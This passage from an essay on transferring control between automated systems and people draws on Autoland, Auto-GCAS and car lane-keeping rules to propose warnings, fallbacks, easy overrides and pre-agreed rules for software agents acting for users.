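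Accidents support this rule more strongly than experiments do, because few experiments have compared announced and unannounced transfers. The rule also conflicts with the need to keep communication brief. An agent should therefore announce only changes in who has control and actions that are hard to undo, and log the rest for the user to read later.

### Warn the person and have a fallback

When control passes to a person, the machine should warn them early and act safely if they do not respond. The driving experiments support the early warning. UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping in cars, requires both. The car must issue a "transition demand" for the driver to take over and, if the driver does not, perform a "minimum-risk manoeuvre", such as stopping.

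The fallback takes time, which limits how long the machine can wait for an answer. For a car that can stop before a hazard,

longest wait = (distance to hazard − stopping distance) / speed

A car travelling at 30 metres per second and braking at 3 metres per second squared needs 150 metres to stop. If it detects roadworks 300 metres ahead, it can wait 5 seconds for the driver to take over before it must brake. If it detects them at 180 metres, it can wait only 1 second, which is too short for most drivers. Braking twice as hard would extend the wait to 3.5 seconds but increase the risk of being hit from behind.

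An aircraft cannot stop in the air, so Autoland's fallback is a complete landing. It lowers the flaps and landing gear, brakes on the runway and shuts down the engines without anyone on board having to take over. Auto-GCAS returns control as soon as the aircraft is on a safe path. That is enough for a pilot who wakes up quickly, like the student Lockheed Martin describes, who regained consciousness during the recovery and pulled up harder. A pilot who stayed unconscious would need something more like Autoland.

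Software agents usually have an easier fallback because they can stop and wait, but stopping can also do damage. If an agent pauses halfway through moving a customer database, some orders may go to the old copy and some to the new one. The agent should work out the safe stopping points before it starts, and ask for any help it needs before it passes the last one. If it stops and other people depend on the result, it should tell them.

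The fallback has to treat silence as a sign that the person cannot take over, and the King Air crew showed that this assumption can be wrong. The mistake does little harm if the fallback is to pause but can do a lot if the fallback is to finish the job, so an agent should not treat a missing reply as permission to send the payment it was asking about.

The evidence for the fallback is weaker than the evidence for the warning. The King Air landing showed that Autoland could land a plane in a real emergency, but it did not test what happens when nobody can take over, because both pilots were conscious and, according to the operator, ready to do so if Autoland malfunctioned.

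### Let the person take control back easily

A person should be able to reverse a transfer with an action that comes naturally, and the system should confirm the reversal. AviationPros' *Garmin Revolutionizes the Aviation Industry with the First Autoland System* explains that a pilot can cancel Autoland with one press of the autopilot key or the disconnect button on the controls, which pilots already use to switch off an ordinary autopilot. The display confirms the change and shows passengers how to turn Autoland back on in case someone cancelled it by accident.

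With a button, designers don't have to decide how hard a push on the controls must be to count as a request, a problem that contributed to the accidents at Miami and Nagoya. A button also makes confirmation simpler, because Autoland is either on or off.

The King Air crew could have cancelled Autoland at any time, but chose to leave it on and monitor it. The operator cited cloud, ice, mountains, the unknown cause of the pressure loss and the "binary (all-or-nothing) function" of the emergency systems. Cancelling Autoland would have returned every task to the pilots at once. They might have preferred, for example, to handle the radio themselves while Autoland flew the aircraft.

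*A pilot-wellness-informed ecological framework for human-autonomy teaming in future fighter aviation* (Midwood, 2026) proposes replacing such all-or-nothing transfers with graded steps that the pilot can reverse. The response would depend on the strength of the evidence that the pilot needs help. The last column of the table lists possible equivalents for a software agent.

| Evidence | In the cockpit | For a software agent |
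|---|---|---|
| Weak | Keep monitoring or ask for confirmation | Note the problem or ask the user |
| Moderate | Simplify displays or defer tasks that are not critical | Postpone minor questions and changes |
| Strong, with severe consequences | Recommend transferring a task, or start a safety mode authorised beforehand | Recommend a change of plan, or suspend an action under a rule the user has set |

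Midwood predicts that graded steps would keep pilots more engaged and help them recover better than abrupt transfers, except when harm is so close that the machine must act at once. This is a proposition for future experiments to test. The King Air crew's reluctance to take back full control is consistent with it, but a single case described by the operator is weak evidence. Graded steps also create more modes, and airline pilots already struggle to keep track of the modes they have.

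The exception matters because going through the steps takes time. If each of three steps lasted two seconds, a pilot four seconds from the ground would crash by the end of the second step. A graded system therefore needs a way to skip to the last step, so it cannot eliminate all abrupt transfers.

Making control easy to take back also conflicts with letting a machine act when the person cannot. A disoriented pilot may feel sure the aircraft is climbing when it is diving, and may try to override the recovery that would save them. Auto-GCAS still has an override, and pilots can switch the system off. This is consistent with putting "do no harm" first, since a faulty recovery the pilot could not stop might cause a crash. A reasonable compromise is an override that takes one clear, deliberate action, so a confused pull on the stick does not cancel the recovery.

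A user should be able to stop a software agent just as easily, and software other than the agent should enforce the stop. The confirmation needs to list what the agent has already done. If it has sent 12 of 40 emails, the user needs to know which 12, because stopping the agent does not unsend them. The agent also should not resume until the user tells it to, or the two may override each other, as the robot operators and their software did.

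There is good evidence that people want to be able to reverse a transfer, and much less about which action is best for reversing it. Autoland's button is sensible, but the King Air crew never used it.

### Agree beforehand so that little needs saying

Much of a transfer of control can be worked out in advance, so that little needs to be said when time is short. The drone operators' spoken "plays" work this way, because what each one involves is already defined for both the operator and the system.

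Auto-GCAS uses even fewer words to warn the pilot. Its designers set the timing in flights with test pilots and chose a recovery close to the one pilots learn in training. Before the system takes over, two arrows on the pilot's display move towards each other and meet as it is about to act. Pilots can understand the arrows at a glance because they already know what will follow.

Lyons and colleagues interviewed 15 test pilots about why they trusted the system. The main reason was that it avoided false alarms. The pilots also valued its reliability in tests, the arrows and the familiar manoeuvre. They had far more experience of the system than an ordinary pilot, so their opinions are better evidence of what earns trust than of how much other pilots will trust it.

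Because the arrows show exactly when the system will act, pilots can also use them to fly closer to the ground. Lyons and colleagues point out that this would violate the assumption that pilots fly as they did before they had the system. A display that explains a safety system can therefore encourage people to rely on it to step in at the last second.

A system can also explain itself outside the emergency, covering its rules in training and its actions in a review afterwards, when the operator has time to ask questions. This fits the finding that a late explanation can distract a driver. However, it does not help during an event that the training left out, which is when the operator most needs to know what the machine is doing.

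Preparation should include everyone the transfer affects. EASA's *Emergency Autoland*, guidance from Europe's aviation regulator, recommends that pilots brief passengers on the system and that air traffic organisations plan how to handle an aircraft using it. In Colorado, the tower controller knew the aircraft would probably stop on the runway and could warn other pilots, but did not know when the airport would reopen.

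Agreements made in advance can cover only the situations people foresee. Autoland's message was written for cases where the pilot had passed out, but here two pilots wearing oxygen masks had chosen to let the system fly. Midwood would therefore attach conditions to any emergency authority granted in advance: certification, a clear announcement, limits on what the machine may do, and a record that others can check.

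For AI agents, this rule has the weakest support of the five. Engineers needed years of flight tests to settle when Auto-GCAS should make one manoeuvre, while a software agent may have thousands of possible actions. In Yan's experiment, people's standing rules mostly just postponed the decision. Agreements are more likely to work if they cover a few kinds of action with serious consequences, such as deleting data, spending money or writing to outsiders, and if people first practise on examples. During practice, a user might see that "never delete" also stops the agent from removing its own temporary files, and correct the rule before a real job depends on it.
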